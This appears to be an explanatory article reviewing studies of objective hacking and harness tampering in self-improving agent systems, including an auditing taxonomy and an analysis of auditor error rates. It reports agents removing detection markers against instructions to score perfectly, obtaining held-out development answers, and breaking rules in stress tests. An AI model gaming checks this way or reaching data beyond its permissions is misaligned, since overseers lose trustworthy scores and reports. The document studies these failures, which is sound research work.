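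Each new agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and received a score of up to 2. The best legitimate score over 150 iterations was 1.67. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers against its instructions, so the check found nothing even though the underlying problem remained. A search guided only by the score would have chosen this agent over the one that had made real progress.

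Unlike AgentBreeder's agent, which scored well on safety by refusing requests, this agent disabled the measurement itself, though perhaps not on purpose. The comments in the edited code describe the change as a move to a more structured log format, so it may have been a careless cleanup, but the effect on the score is the same either way.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent, and found that objective hacking was more frequent when they left it visible. They give no counts, so we can't tell from this case how common the problem is.

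### Attempted cheating in the Meta-Agent Challenge

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (June 2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues looked for cheating across many runs of their benchmark. A coding agent has 12 hours to write an agent for competition mathematics, graduate-level science or competitive programming, and 24 hours to write one for repairing software or working in a command-line terminal. It can test its drafts on development questions, but the final score comes from separate test questions.

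The coding agents work for hours in a Linux environment and can call a scoring service, which gives them more room to cheat than a model has in Meta Agent Search. Lu and colleagues therefore kept all answers in a second container, which ran the submitted agents and returned limited feedback. An auditor based on Claude Opus 4.6 then read the records of each finished run.

The models tested were:

- Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6
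- GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4
- Gemini 3.1 Pro
- open-weight models from the GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek families.

Stronger models have since appeared, including Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 series, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of a model and a task type, running each three times. Only five combinations beat the average of the human-built baseline, four with Claude models and one with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. One of the five scored 0.557 against the baseline's 0.555. Results varied a lot between runs. The agents that GPT-5.4 wrote for software repair solved from 7% to 50% of the test tasks.

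The auditor flagged five of the 117 runs, about 4%, for attempted cheating, and none of the attempts raised a test score. At least three of the five were runs of GPT-5.3-Codex, and each of those three had the lowest score among that model's runs on its task. The model may have tried to cheat because its honest work was going badly, or the attempts may have used up time and lowered the scores, but three cases are too few to tell.

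The defences failed once while Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, when GPT-5.3-Codex obtained the answers to all 591 development questions in science. The answers didn't help on the test, which used other questions. But a separate test protects only the final result. In a search like Meta Agent Search, leaked validation answers could put a worthless design into the archive with a high score, and the meta agent would learn from it.

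Lu and colleagues also ran a stress test in which the agent being built had no valid credential for calling its model, so there was almost no honest way to succeed. The coding agent broke the rules in seven of eight trials and still managed to produce a valid agent in the eighth. That rate applies only to this artificial situation. But when the researchers directly asked leading models to attack the evaluation, the models refused almost every time. Refusing a direct request is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can't do its task honestly.

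The stress test also tested the auditor, which agreed with a human on all eight verdicts. Only one of the eight trials was clean, so the test barely tested whether the auditor wrongly flags clean runs.

Some of what the coding agents wrote made cheating less likely. The best software-repair agent, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, contains a rule that stops it from editing test files. Several other agents were badly engineered and scored zero because they hadn't saved their partial answers when time ran out.

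### How the harness-tampering audit classifies changes

Wang, Zhang and Shao's *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, published in September 2026, examines records that other researchers had released, whereas the Meta-Agent Challenge was a new experiment with built-in defences. The audit covers the main runs of ADAS, AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents. It also covers ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its working files but doesn't redesign agents.

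The audit treats all the edits of one iteration as a unit and looks for places where they distort how the system produces or handles its results. Each finding gets two labels. One gives the part of the improvement loop where the fault lies:

- **Execution** sets up and runs an agent.
- **Evaluation** turns what the agent did into scores or judgements.
- **Selection** decides which agents to keep or prefer.
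- **Recording** stores versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation** passes agents, records or memory on to later iterations.

The other label names the obligation that failed. There are seven, and the examples in this table are invented to illustrate them:

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Treating long answers as correct ones |
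| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving a perfect score in place of the measured one |
| Procedural integrity | A step follows the procedure that governs it | Skipping a required second check |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within the permitted boundary | Reading held-out answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data stay as they should be | Rewriting a test file |
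| Provenance and source attribution | A result belongs to the right agent, run and version | Crediting an agent with its parent's score |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Dropping failed questions before averaging |

Neither label depends on the model's intent or on whether the change helped the agent, so "tampering" is a misleading word for some of what the audit counts. Nobody would call the bug that scrambled the critics' comments in ADAS's best puzzle-solving agent cheating, but it would arguably qualify as tampering, because the text that reached the model no longer matched what the critics had written.

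### What the auditor flagged

The auditor was GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, which examined each iteration in a single call. It reported the following:

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Largest reported share by part of the loop | Largest reported share by obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Execution, 42% | Procedural integrity, 41% |
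| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | Evaluation, 59% | Procedural integrity, 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | Recording, 30% | Representational fidelity, 27% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | Evaluation, 38% | Provenance, 48% |

ScientistOne had findings in 29.6% of its iterations. ADAS had 145 findings, an average of 1.12 per iteration, which implies about 130 iterations. Of these, 110 had at least one finding.

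In ADAS, the search program does the scoring and keeps the archive. The findings that Luna places under evaluation or selection therefore presumably concern a step inside the generated agent, such as a critic that grades draft answers.

59% of the HyperAgents findings concern evaluation, although Zhang and colleagues kept the official evaluator out of the system's reach. They probably involve evaluation code that the agents wrote for their own use, such as code that records past scores. Faults in that code could give later iterations wrong information without changing the official score.

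Luna is also much better at finding faults than at classifying them. In tests, it found 74.9% of deliberately planted faults, but it matched only 40.2% of all the planted faults to the right part of the loop and 46.0% to the right obligation. It therefore got the part of the loop right for little more than half of the faults it found, so the 42% and 41% for ADAS are rough estimates.

### How long the findings persisted

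Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent in each run and counted the findings it had inherited. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 0.3 in AFlow. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The ADAS records don't contain enough information to reconstruct which agents descended from which.

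When an early fault survives for 80 iterations, every later agent in that line builds on it. This is a reason to review more than the latest changes, since a reviewer who missed the fault when it appeared might never see it again.

But survival doesn't show that the faults helped the agents win. An edit with no effect on the score can persist because nothing removes it. At the average rates in the table, an agent would collect 5.2 findings over five or six steps of ancestry in HyperAgents, and 3.5 over about three steps in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Showing that selection favours tampering would require comparing the best agents with others that have equally long ancestries, which the paper doesn't report.

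### Testing the 84.6% figure

Wang and colleagues measured how often auditors go wrong by having another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, plant pairs of edits in real changes. Each pair had a tampering edit and a harmless one, at the same location and with the same apparent purpose. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

That sounds low, but one iteration can contain many places where a false alarm is possible. Suppose that an iteration contains no tampering, that it has ten such places, and that errors at different places are independent. The chance of at least one false flag is then

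1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

With 29 places it is about 85%, almost exactly the ADAS figure. So in principle, an auditor with Luna's error rate could flag 84.6% of iterations in a system with no tampering.

Independent false alarms don't explain the number of findings, though. With 29 places where a false alarm could occur, Luna should average about 1.8 false flags per iteration, but it averaged only 1.12 findings. About 18 places would give an average of 1.12, but then only 69% of iterations would have a flag, which is lower than the actual share. Independent false alarms can't match both numbers because the findings are spread too evenly, with at least 75 of the 110 flagged iterations having exactly one.

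One possible reason is that most ADAS agents share some feature, perhaps from the common framework or prompt, that Luna flags each time, rightly or wrongly. Another is that Luna tends to return one finding when asked to look for tampering. It can't always do this, since it found nothing in more than 80% of AFlow's iterations. But AFlow's low figure could also come from its smaller changes, since three harmless places per iteration that Luna could flag would be enough to produce an 18% false-flag rate.

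Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real faults in the ADAS runs.

Both error rates may also be wrong for ADAS. Wang and colleagues planted their edits in changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, but not ADAS, where the meta agent writes a complete new function each time. The 6.3% false alarm rate counts only flags on the planted harmless edits, not on the surrounding code, so the rate for ordinary code is unknown. It could well be lower, because ordinary code wasn't written to resemble tampering.

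Human checks of the ADAS findings would settle much of this. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes, but their main text gives no error rate for it. The main text also has no worked example from ADAS and leaves the case studies to supplementary material. There is better evidence that tampering happens, because they modelled the planted edits in their test on cases they had identified by hand in real runs. This is little guide to how often it happens.

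A cheap next step would be to repeat the audit with Gemini 3.7 Flash to check for false alarms. In the same tests, Gemini found 24.8% of the planted tampering but flagged only 0.2% of the harmless edits. At that rate, even if every iteration had 29 harmless places, only about 6% of iterations would get a false flag. If Gemini flagged a large share of the ADAS iterations, false alarms would be a much less likely explanation for the flags.

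### Whether the audit contradicts the ADAS authors

Hu and colleagues inspected the generated code by hand and report no harmful behaviour. That report could be true even if all 145 audit findings were correct, because the audit and the inspection covered different kinds of problems. An agent that credits an answer to the wrong draft counts as an audit finding, but it doesn't delete files or contact outside servers, so someone reading the code for destructive commands would have little reason to flag it.

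In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues report finding no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, but they also describe the agent that removed the markers.

The audit is more relevant to whether the ADAS scores can be trusted, but it doesn't show that they were inflated. A change can count as tampering without raising the score, and some of the flagged faults may have lowered it. Repairing the flagged code in each agent and running it again on the same questions would test this directly. A large drop in the scores would mean that part of the reported improvement came from the faults.
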